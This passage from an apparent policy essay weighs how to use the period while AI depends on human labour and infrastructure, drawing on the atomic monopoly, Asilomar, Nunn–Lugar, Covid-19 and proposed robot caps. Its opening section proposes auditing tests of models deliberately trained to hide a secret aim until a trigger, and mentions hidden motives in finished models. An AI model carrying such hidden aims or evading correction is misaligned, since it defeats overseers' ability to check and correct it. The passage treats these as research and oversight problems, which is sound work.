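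The timing of a slowdown matters too. A year gained when AI is already an expert researcher could yield more alignment work than a year gained today, provided that people can trust the AI. This is why Plan A puts its longest pause at that level. MIRI's draft stops earlier, giving up the help to avoid the risk.

### Signs that people are using the time well

In one useful test, a team would train a model to pursue a secret aim but behave well until a certain condition was met. A second team would examine the model without knowing whether it had a secret aim, and report what it found. Outside evaluators could repeat the test on every new generation of models and publish both the successes and the false alarms. If the second team kept succeeding as models became smarter, good behavior in tests would be much stronger evidence of safety than it is now. Success only on weak models would show that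 people were not ready for strong ones.

Better predictions of how training changes a model's behavior would also be a sign of progress. Before training a model, researchers could write down how they expect a change in its training to affect its honesty or willingness to break rules, and afterward test it on tasks it had not seen. Fixing bad behavior after it appears shows much less understanding, and won't work for a failure that emerges only when people can no longer correct it.

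Companies should also be able to show where their AI labor goes. Anthropic now publishes how it divides computing power between making AI more capable and making it safe, but warns that this doesn't fully measure its safety effort because safety research needs less computing power. Readers would learn more from the number of agent-hours and experienced researchers devoted to each, and from how much of the AI's alignment work people had checked. If the agents' output grew tenfold but the number of people able to judge it stayed the same, most of the extra research would be of unknown value.

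Finally, companies have to be willing to stop a project because of evidence. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small start, although no safety incident or warning prompted it. It would be more convincing if a company found signs of a hidden motive in a finished model, told outsiders, and returned to an earlier stage of training even though a competitor was about to overtake it.

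## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

How people used earlier temporary advantages is some guide to how they will use this one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Many American officials expected the monopoly to end but did not know when. Some wanted to use the time to put the technology under international control, but their serious efforts lasted little more than a year.

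### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

One of the earliest forecasts of how long the atomic lead would last was also one of the most accurate. In September 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant wrote that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of building the bomb, predicted 20 years. President Harry Truman thought the Soviet Union would never build one, according to War on the Rocks, a website about military affairs.

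The official estimates fell between these extremes. The CIA historian Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces them through nearly three years:

| Date of estimate | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
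| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| August 24, 1949 | No change |

The last of these estimates went out five days before the Soviet test. As the analysts learned more, they had narrowed their forecast toward the later end of the range, away from the actual date. The July 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (Atomic Archive) gives mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date.

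The analysts' main mistake was to assume that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviet program back. They expected a shortage because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore and prewar geological surveys showed little uranium in the Soviet Union. By 1946, however, Soviet miners were extracting poor but usable ore from deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about.

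The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt the surveys. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Total American production was 3–5 tons a year. Chemists could use such calcium to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody knew of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. Shipping papers later showed some of it going to a known uranium plant near Moscow. With that much calcium, the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough for a much larger program than was possible if the surveys were right. The analysts still trusted the surveys and concluded that the program was going badly.

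American analysts also used their own country's project as a timetable. In June 1947 they supposed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The Americans had needed another 31 months to test a bomb, and the same pace would put a Soviet test in January 1950. But the Soviet scientists had advantages that the Americans had lacked. They knew that a bomb would work, and they had German specialists, stolen designs and an official American account of the project. Groves had backed its publication, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. The CIA's analysts still thought in 1950 that spying on the American project had not helped the Soviet Union.

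Few people in Washington seem to have treated the date of the first Soviet bomb as urgent. Of about 80 estimates that the CIA's analysts produced between 1946 and 1949, none was devoted to the subject. The analysts were busy with Berlin, Italy and whether Stalin wanted war. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, other analysts followed Soviet production of heavy water without knowing that the Soviet program had chosen graphite, the other material that can be used to run a plutonium reactor.

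Bush and Conant probably did better because they started from the simpler assumption that capable scientists elsewhere could repeat what Americans had done. Groves knew more than almost anyone about the industrial effort involved, and this knowledge misled him. In 1948 he was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

### Why owning the mines seemed better than inspecting them

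In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on the bomb, and called for international control. The State Department then asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to work out how such control could operate. Their report, finished in March 1946, became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the work.

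In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first tried to design a system of inspection, but gave up on it as the main safeguard. Their chief difficulty was that power and bomb programs need mostly the same mines and plants. An inspector would have to judge what a government intended to do with its uranium, and that intention might change overnight.

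The work would also need many inspectors, perhaps 300 for a single uranium enrichment plant. They would have to check employees as well as meters, and keep track of scientists and perhaps students. Good scientists wouldn't want such a job. An agency that did no research would soon fall behind the people it was watching, and could hardly search for a factory that used a process it didn't know existed. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

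Barnard and colleagues proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own everything dangerous. It alone would mine and refine uranium, make plutonium and enriched uranium, and study atomic explosives. Governments and companies could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and, with some supervision, operate certain power plants.

Ownership would make cheating much easier to prove. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any mine run by a country would be a violation, even if its purpose was peaceful. An inspector who found one would not have to find out where the ore was going, and other countries could act without waiting for signs of a bomb.

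The scheme depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so that whoever controlled uranium controlled atomic energy. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged that the problem would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

They also planned for failure. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. A government that seized those on its territory would reveal its intentions at once, and its rivals could use the plants on theirs. This would prevent a surprise attack and give everybody about the same time to prepare, though it would give no permanent protection against atomic war.

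Barnard and colleagues based part of the plan on the belief that producers could "denature" bomb material, leaving it useful in power plants but very difficult to turn into weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that this is impossible. Some reactors that the plan left to governments would therefore have been closer to a bomb program than Barnard and colleagues thought.

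Under the plan, the United States would give up its lead in stages, starting with information and control of raw materials. The committee overseeing the consultants estimated that the first disclosures might save a capable rival up to a year in a five-year program. Barnard and colleagues thought this was acceptable because they expected the American position to change profoundly within 5 to 20 years anyway, and they wanted to give up the temporary advantage in return for a system that might last.

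### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch kept the Authority but changed the terms. In his speech of June 14, 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no country able to veto it. The United States would wait until the controls and punishments were working before it stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had. Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

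Zaidi and Dafoe consider the order of steps in Baruch's plan more important than the veto. An early step was a survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States could have learned where the Soviet deposits were and then abandoned the plan, having given up little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. The earlier plan had a milder version of the same problem, because it also left handing over the bombs until the end.

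The veto received much more attention. Several people thought it hardly mattered, because if the Soviet Union broke the agreement, other countries would have to decide whether to go to war, and a vote in the Security Council would not stop them. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was essential, so he had little room to compromise.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Gromyko (1946), proposed the reverse order in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, so each side was now asking the other to take the main risk first. Every country would give up atomic weapons, and the United States would have to destroy its stock within three months of the treaty coming into force. Governments would punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would remain.

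The Soviet position later softened a little, at least in public. In July, Gromyko told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to approve a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved it two days later. The cables appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, where the historian David Holloway explains that the Americans had been gaining an advantage by saying that the Soviet proposals included no international control.

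On December 30, 1946, the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report that included Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The report was only a recommendation to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, token debate continued into 1948, but the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The American monopoly lasted more than two and a half years after that.

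### Preventive war

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, while only the United States had atomic weapons. According to the historian Gentile, the idea of striking the Soviet Union before it could launch an atomic attack became widespread among military planners, although leaders often discussed it cryptically because Americans disliked the thought of striking first. Its supporters included the Air Force generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also wanted to threaten war to obtain international control, and a member of one audience remembered him recommending an attack.

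The government never came close to doing it. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons, and the most basic is that the United States had few bombs. It had 13 at the end of 1947, 50 in 1948 and more than 100 in 1949, and it had trouble assembling and delivering them. Planners did not know where many of the targets were. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilization, and would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Crude estimates put the death toll in the millions for the Soviets and in the hundreds of thousands or more for America's allies. The American public had just been through a world war and wanted its soldiers home.

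Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last also helped to keep the peace. One American war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, and people who expected that much time had little reason to risk war. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that solid evidence of Soviet progress could have rallied support for war. A correct forecast might therefore have led to either more urgent diplomacy or an attack.

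Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after the monopoly had ended. Time's *Background For War* (1950) sets out the argument that America's effective superiority would never again be so great. By then the Soviet Union already had the bomb, so an attack could no longer prevent it from getting one.

### Whether there was a deal to be had

Chace (1996) argues in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement to check the spread of nuclear weapons if Truman's government had followed the approach of officials such as Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. In August 1945 Stimson turned against keeping the technology secret and using the monopoly to put pressure on the Soviet Union. In Chace's view, the politics of the early Cold War ruined a workable plan.

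Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. In August 1945, before the United States had offered him anything, Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb. He opposed letting in foreign inspectors, who could have undermined his government and located the plants that American generals were talking about bombing. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Truman did refuse to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not make its own, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

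Espionage made an agreement harder to reach. Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist on the American project, had passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, so Stalin already had some of what the United States was offering to share. Stalin did not have everything, though. In 1946 his engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. The discovery of Soviet spies also gave Americans a reason to distrust the Soviet Union, although historians disagree about how much it changed policy.

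The evidence favors the pessimists, at least for 1946. Better terms from Baruch would have removed some Soviet objections but would not have changed Stalin's decision to have a bomb. The optimists have a stronger case for 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before the weapon existed. Roosevelt came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk, and nobody tested the idea. The Soviet records are also much thinner than the American ones. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

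### What the monopoly achieved

The bomb allowed the United States to send most of its army home while keeping a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. It is harder to say whether the bomb prevented an invasion. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, but American military leaders generally believed that it wanted to avoid a war anyway, and CIA analysts repeatedly said the same.

The atomic monopoly brought the United States few visible concessions. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped the bomb would strengthen his position against the Soviet Union, but found that it wasn't helping and turned to international control late in 1945. Stalin did agree that December to create the UN commission, which committed him to very little. In 1948 he blockaded West Berlin, although only the United States had atomic bombs. He could reasonably guess that the Americans would not start a world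 war over most of the things they wanted from him.

The Americans did use the time to improve their own position. By the end of the monopoly they had a growing arsenal, and a law of August 1946 had put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Atomic scientists fought hard for civilian control, and one historian thinks they put far more energy into that than into examining the plans for international control. According to the National Security Archive, an interim network for detecting foreign atomic tests was in routine operation by the spring of 1949, only a few months before the Soviet test. Many policymakers had opposed such a program because they were so sure of the American lead.

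### How far the comparison with AI goes

This is a single case, and one large accident could have changed the outcome. The intelligence failure is probably the part that applies best to AI. Analysts measured one bottleneck carefully but gave too little weight to signs that the Soviet Union had found a way around it. Forecasts of self-sufficient AI that rely on the supply of gearboxes, or on how fast factories make robots today, could fail in the same way. But robot makers advertise their products, and a secret program on the Soviet scale would be harder to build from parts that outsiders can count.

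Every plan for international control of atomic weapons needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons the plan would deny it. People do not need an AI system's consent to limit robots or keep technicians employed, but they may need each other's consent. The proposed deal between the United States and China would face the same difficulty as the Baruch Plan over who gives up what first. It might also lack that plan's physical advantage, because AI has no raw material as easy to single out as uranium.

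The bomb was hard to use as leverage because the consequences of using it would have been so severe. Human leverage over AI could have the same weakness. If hospitals, banks and armies ran on AI, people who threatened to stop repairing the data centers would also be threatening themselves, so the AI and its owners might not believe them.

The comparison fails because a rival state ended the American monopoly, while the people who build AI systems are themselves working to end the systems' dependence on them. The United States tried to make its monopoly last by buying up uranium and restricting exports, but it did not control the Soviet Union. The people building AI could slow down without first persuading a rival like Stalin, although each company and country has competitors to worry about. But Americans in 1946 at least agreed that they would be worse off when their monopoly ended, whereas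 many of the people automating chip factories and power plants expect to be better off when AI no longer depends on people.

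## Later windows: gene splicing, Soviet weapons and Covid-19

During the American atomic monopoly, US officials seriously sought international control of the bomb for little more than a year. Others have used limited time better. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments while they worked out safety rules. From 1991 the United States paid to secure and destroy Soviet weapons while Russia was poor enough to accept the help. Governments had two chances to act during Covid-19. Most wasted the first, a few weeks in early 2020, and the second was the months before vaccines arrived.

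### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA out of one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made such a molecule in 1972 using a virus that can cause cancer. Robert Pollack worried that it might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists grow in bulk and that lives in the human gut. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and put the work on hold. At a meeting the next summer, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms, and the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks.

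The academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which published an open letter on July 26, 1974. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The 11 signers admitted that nobody had demonstrated any danger.

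They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, to use the pause to set up a committee that would test the hazards, find ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. They called for scientists from around the world to meet early in 1975. The letter set no end date for the pause, but the meeting gave everyone a deadline for a first answer.

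Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for MIRI of what the episode might teach people preparing for AI, that some scientists protested the pause but every laboratory kept to it. The conference ran from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, on the California coast. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that participants spent some of their free time designing safer bacteria. On the last evening, a law professor explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if a recombinant organism hurt somebody. According to Grace, the talk scared the audience and encouraged them to agree on something the next day.

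They agreed to end the pause for most experiments. The summary statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), describes four levels of risk and the precautions for each. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear lab coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they needed airlocks, showers and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including any that copied DNA from highly dangerous germs.

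The official guidelines (NIH 1976) followed on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied to every laboratory that NIH ran or funded. NIH could enforce them by withholding money, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out. Companies were free to ignore them but apparently never did.

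The guidelines came only just in time. Donald Fredrickson, the director of NIH, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements were losing their hold on scientists, and some communities were threatening to restrict or ban the research. He therefore issued the rules before finishing an environmental review, and opponents sued the next year. The rules needed revising within six months, but they had no procedure for revision and stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. Fredrickson thought the molecular biologists should have consulted experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic.

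The pause achieved what its organizers had asked for, but nobody can say whether it would have prevented a disaster, because the feared dangers turned out to be close to non-existent. Grace notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed. She also gives an example of how good rules might still have achieved little. If organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an escape, the procedures would remove half the problem if the organisms cause stomach aches. If a single escape would destroy civilization, they would delay that by about a month.

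Critics have complained more about what the scientists left out. The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, although one working group recommended a treaty against military uses. According to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the Soviet Union had recently begun a huge secret biological weapons program, and members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and another university had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way to get rich.

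The public had little say at Asilomar, where most of the people deciding how much risk everyone else should bear were scientists who wanted to get on with their experiments. Shobita Parthasarathy suggests in a Science editorial that the conference's reputation as a success may have made it harder for scientists to take public concerns seriously, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025). Excluding the public did not keep it quiet for long. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings on research at its universities, and members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the field, none of which passed. Fredrickson had reservations when the government added lay members to the NIH committee, but he later decided that they had eased the political conflict, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy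 over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

Berg and his fellow organizer David Baltimore reply that the meeting worked because it stuck to scientific questions. They are probably right. At a much broader conference on the fiftieth anniversary, 300 people discussed topics from synthetic cells to capitalism and produced 27 separate statements, but no joint decision like the one in 1975. The narrow agenda allowed the 1975 meeting to finish on time, but it left out the most dangerous use of the technology.

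### Soviet weapons, 1991 to 2014

A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears that the Soviet government would lose control of its nuclear arsenal. That November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed spending up to $400 million from the US defense budget to help destroy Soviet weapons, store and move them safely, and stop them from spreading, and Congress agreed. The Soviet Union collapsed two weeks after President George H. W. Bush signed the law, according to NTI (2012), a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers.

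The collapse left warheads in four countries, and three of them, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, agreed to give theirs up. Russia kept its weapons but was short of money to guard them. American funds bought fences, cameras and storage sites, and paid for work such as cutting up submarines. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) shows how far the program had got by May 2013:

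| | At the start | Eliminated by May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Land-based long-range missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |

Few disarmament efforts have achieved as much, though deactivated warheads are not necessarily taken apart and Russia always intended to keep an arsenal.

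The program was also fairly cheap. The United States provided $6.4 billion for it and related programs in the former Soviet Union during their first decade, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. By 2013 the yearly budget was about $1.65 billion, but much of it went to other parts of the world.

Progress was slowest with the uranium and plutonium that thieves or terrorists could turn into a bomb. After ten years, American security systems helped protect only 32% of Russia's supply. In *Additional Russian Cooperation Needed to Facilitate U.S. Efforts to Improve Security*, GAO blamed Russia for not letting Americans into many sites. In 2007 the Americans still had neither access to two sites with vast amounts of material nor an agreement to work there, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Russia also refused to open major plants in three closed cities that made material for weapons.

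By 2012 Russia could pay for the work itself and did not want American contractors at secret military sites. It let the main agreement expire in June 2013 and accepted a narrower one that excluded its defense ministry. In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all remaining cooperation. The Americans had planned to keep helping until January 2018, three years longer.

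GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) found that the United States had finished many but not all of its planned security upgrades. American specialists can no longer visit the Russian sites, so they know little about conditions there. Outside experts think Russia has probably kept up its defenses against intruders but doubt that it is doing enough to stop theft by employees. By one estimate, Russia has at least 120,000 kilograms of plutonium, and 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

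The program used most of its time well, but it could not reach the places that Russia had most reason to hide. Its access lasted only as long as Russia wanted American help.

### Covid-19, January to December 2020

China reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, and Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30. Governments then had a few weeks to prepare tests, protective equipment and plans for isolating the sick before the virus spread widely in most countries.

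Most governments waited, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which investigated at the World Health Organization's request, concluded in 2021 that February 2020 had been a lost month. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry used the same phrase about Britain in its November 2025 report on political decisions. Relying on modeling, it estimated that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July, a reduction of 48%, if Britain's lockdown of March 23 had begun one week earlier. The inquiry also thought that faster action in February and early March might have made a lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

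The United States lost much of February to a faulty test. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, began sending kits to state and local laboratories early that month. Within days, many laboratories reported that the kits gave positive results for samples that contained no virus. The CDC later found that it had contaminated one component and designed another badly. Federal rules discouraged hospitals and universities from using their own tests until regulators relaxed the rules on February 29. In 2023 the inspector general of the US health department blamed weaknesses in the CDC's internal controls. The CDC had money, expertise and clear responsibility for the test, but the country had made itself dependent on a single product and had no quick substitute when it failed.

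Vaccine developers used the same weeks much better. Moderna and scientists at NIH settled on a design two days after the genome appeared, and the first volunteer was injected on March 16. They were fast because they had spent years studying related viruses and a new way of making vaccines. They also had one clear job, while a minister in February had to choose among dozens of unpopular measures against a threat that might still have faded.

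From March 2020 onward, restrictions on daily life delayed infections, which gave researchers time to test treatments and develop vaccines. In June a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators, so people who caught the virus later had a better chance of surviving. The US government ordered vaccines in bulk before anyone knew whether they worked, so factories could start production during the trials. Britain began vaccinating the public on December 8, about eight and a half months after its lockdown began. In the spring, officials had commonly said that a vaccine would take at least 12–18 months.

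Governments used these months unevenly. The UK inquiry found that Britain again acted too late against a second wave in the autumn. The inquiry accepted that lockdowns saved lives but also described lasting harm to children, the economy and people with other illnesses. That harm would have been much harder to justify if no vaccine had arrived, and in March 2020 nobody knew that one would.

### Comparing the cases

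| Case | Was the end date known? | Was there a defined task? | Did someone have authority and money? | Did success need a rival's consent? | Was the time used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 | No, and most official forecasts were too late | Yes, from March 1946 | Only within the United States | Yes, the Soviet Union's | Briefly for international control, steadily for building bombs |
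| Gene splicing, 1974–1976 | Partly, since the 1975 meeting set a deadline | Yes, to judge the risks and write safety rules | Yes, through NIH funding | No, for laboratory safety | Yes |
| Soviet weapons, 1991–2014 | No | Yes, to secure and destroy weapons | Yes | Yes, Russia's | Mostly, until Russia withdrew |
| Covid-19, January–March 2020 | No, though it was clearly short | Partly | Yes | No | Poorly |
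| Covid-19, March–December 2020 | No | Yes for vaccines, less so for restrictions | Yes | No | Well for vaccines, unevenly otherwise |

A known end date seems to matter least. People got a lot done without knowing when Russia would stop cooperating or when a vaccine would be ready. Authority and money were not enough in February 2020. A defined task looks more useful, probably because it lets people see when they are falling behind. But a defined task was not enough for the plan for international atomic control, which also needed the agreement of a government that wanted its own bomb. Russia had to consent too in the 1990s, but it was being offered money to give up weapons it could hardly afford to guard.

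This pattern is weak. The table's four yes-or-no questions about the conditions have 16 possible combinations of answers, but the table has only five rows, and two of those are about the same pandemic. It is also easier to call a task "defined" after somebody has completed it.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. People remember and investigate wasted time when a disaster follows, but successful preparations leave little to notice. Programmers with a known deadline and a precise task spent years fixing computers that could not handle the year 2000, and many people now remember the problem as a false alarm. Other successes may have left no record, so people could be better at using limited time than famous cases suggest. The bias can also run the other way. Scientists celebrate Asilomar partly because it makes them look responsible, and its rules never had to stop a truly dangerous organism.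 Three later cases can suggest what to check in a plan for AI, but not how likely the plan is to work.

### What the AI window has and lacks

The period when AI physically depends on people has some of the advantages in the table. People have had warning, and there is plenty of money. Researchers can already list useful jobs, none of which needs an AI system's consent.

The biologists of 1974 needed to agree on rules for handling bacteria, and microbiologists already knew how to handle dangerous ones. By contrast, alignment work has no clear end point, because there is no agreed test for whether an AI system is aligned. Solving alignment is therefore closer to preparing for a pandemic than to making a vaccine. Smaller tasks with a clear result, such as finding the hidden aim in a deliberately misaligned model, would be easier to fund, and their neglect would be much easier to notice.

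Recombinant DNA research was a small field that depended mostly on one public funder, NIH, and AI has no equivalent. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspects a voluntary agreement like the one at Asilomar would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. Berg believed that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before companies became involved, but it is much too late for that in AI, where the leading companies pay for their own research. A strict limit on AI might also need a rival country's consent, as atomic control did. The biologists tended to consider their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be, which is a reason to have outsiders judge each company's models.

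In one respect, delay matters less for AI's physical dependence on people than it did for Covid-19. In Britain in March 2020, infections were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay multiplied them by about three to five. If the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow by only 6% during a month's delay. Governments that acted a few months late could still catch up. This applies only to machinery. AI research is moving much faster, and a few months' delay there could do far more harm.

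The most practical warning comes from the Soviet weapons program, in which Russia let foreigners into sensitive places while it needed their money and shut them out when it no longer did. AI companies currently need permits, power lines, skilled workers and public tolerance, so governments can probably obtain inspection rights today that they could not obtain later. The program is also a reason to start with the sites that matter most. The Americans did a great deal of work where Russia let them in, but after more than 20 years they had still not reached some of the plants that worried them.

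## Capping the number and abilities of robots

An AI company can copy software in seconds, but somebody has to build every robot, so governments still have time to decide how many robots there will be and what they can do. The most detailed proposal for limiting their number is in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, proposes limiting robots' abilities instead.

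### Zones and permits

Under Plan A, the countries in the deal would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which the other members could inspect much as they inspect data centers. They would then let production of robots and AI chips rise at most fourfold a year. Each country would have a cap, and companies would need a tradable permit for every robot. In the scenario, the US cap for 2032 is 80 million robots, along with computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Companies want so many more robots than the cap allows that a permit costs about $200,000.

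Governments would auction the permits and pay the proceeds to their citizens, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. If the number of robots in America rose fourfold in a year to 80 million, companies would need 60 million new permits. At $200,000 each, the permits would cost $12 trillion, or about $35,000 for every American. The payments in the scenario start at $25,000 a person in 2033, according to Astral Codex Ten.

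Astral Codex Ten gives two main reasons for the zones. The first is to keep rivals roughly equal. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be nine times as large after ten years and could easily crush the second. The second reason is that somebody could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon. The cap on robots would also make it harder for a country to rebuild its chip factories quickly if the deal broke down. None of this requires AI systems to remain dependent on human workers, and the caps are far too high to keep them dependent.

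### What fourfold growth allows

A cap that lets the number of robots grow fourfold a year, or double every six months, has an effect only if the number would otherwise grow faster. Complicated machines have rarely multiplied that fast. Epoch AI collected cases in which war suddenly raised demand. American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War, and synthetic rubber production grew slightly faster. But production of fighter planes grew only 2.8-fold a year, Soviet tanks 1.9-fold, and artillery shells for Ukraine 1.7-fold.

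Humanoid robots are now doubling every six months, the fastest rate Plan A would allow, though from a tiny base. If production kept growing fourfold a year from the 16,000 built in 2025, factories would make about 16 million in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that producing more than 15 million a year by then would require things to go unusually well, even after a huge jump in demand at the end of 2027. Later growth might also fall short of the limit, since the forecasts of an industrial explosion discussed earlier have robots or the whole economy doubling about once a year, half as often as Plan A would allow.

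The AI Futures Project evidently expects faster growth than that, since nobody would pay $200,000 for a permit if permits were plentiful. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a mostly admiring review, says the scenario should have explained its robot forecasts in more detail. Without that detail, it is hard to judge whether the cap would slow anything.

It would allow a great many robots. If the American total kept growing fourfold a year from 80 million, it would pass 5 billion after three years, or about 15 robots for each person. The limits in the scenario do tighten. Computing power grows about fivefold a year until 2033, then only 1.3-fold to twofold a year until 2040, according to a passage quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year. But if the number of robots grew fourfold once more after 2032 and then grew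 at the slowest of these rates, the United States would still have more than a billion by 2040.

A cap of 80 million robots in one country is higher than both the millions of bodies that Cotra thinks an AI population would need and the tens of millions of people who may support today's systems. The cap therefore would not preserve people's leverage in 2032, though they would still have leverage if robots could not do some necessary jobs.

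A tighter limit could lengthen the window significantly. The table applies four limits to the middle estimate of the window. In that estimate, the world has 2 million humanoids in early 2032, the total doubles yearly to 32 million, and companies then take two more years to put them all to work.

| Fastest growth allowed from 2032 | What 80 million robots become in three years | When the window closes |
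|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year (Plan A) | 5.1 billion | Early 2038, as with no limit |
| Doubling every year | 640 million | Early 2038, as with no limit |
| Doubling every two years | 226 million | Early 2042 |
| Doubling every three years | 160 million | Early 2046 |

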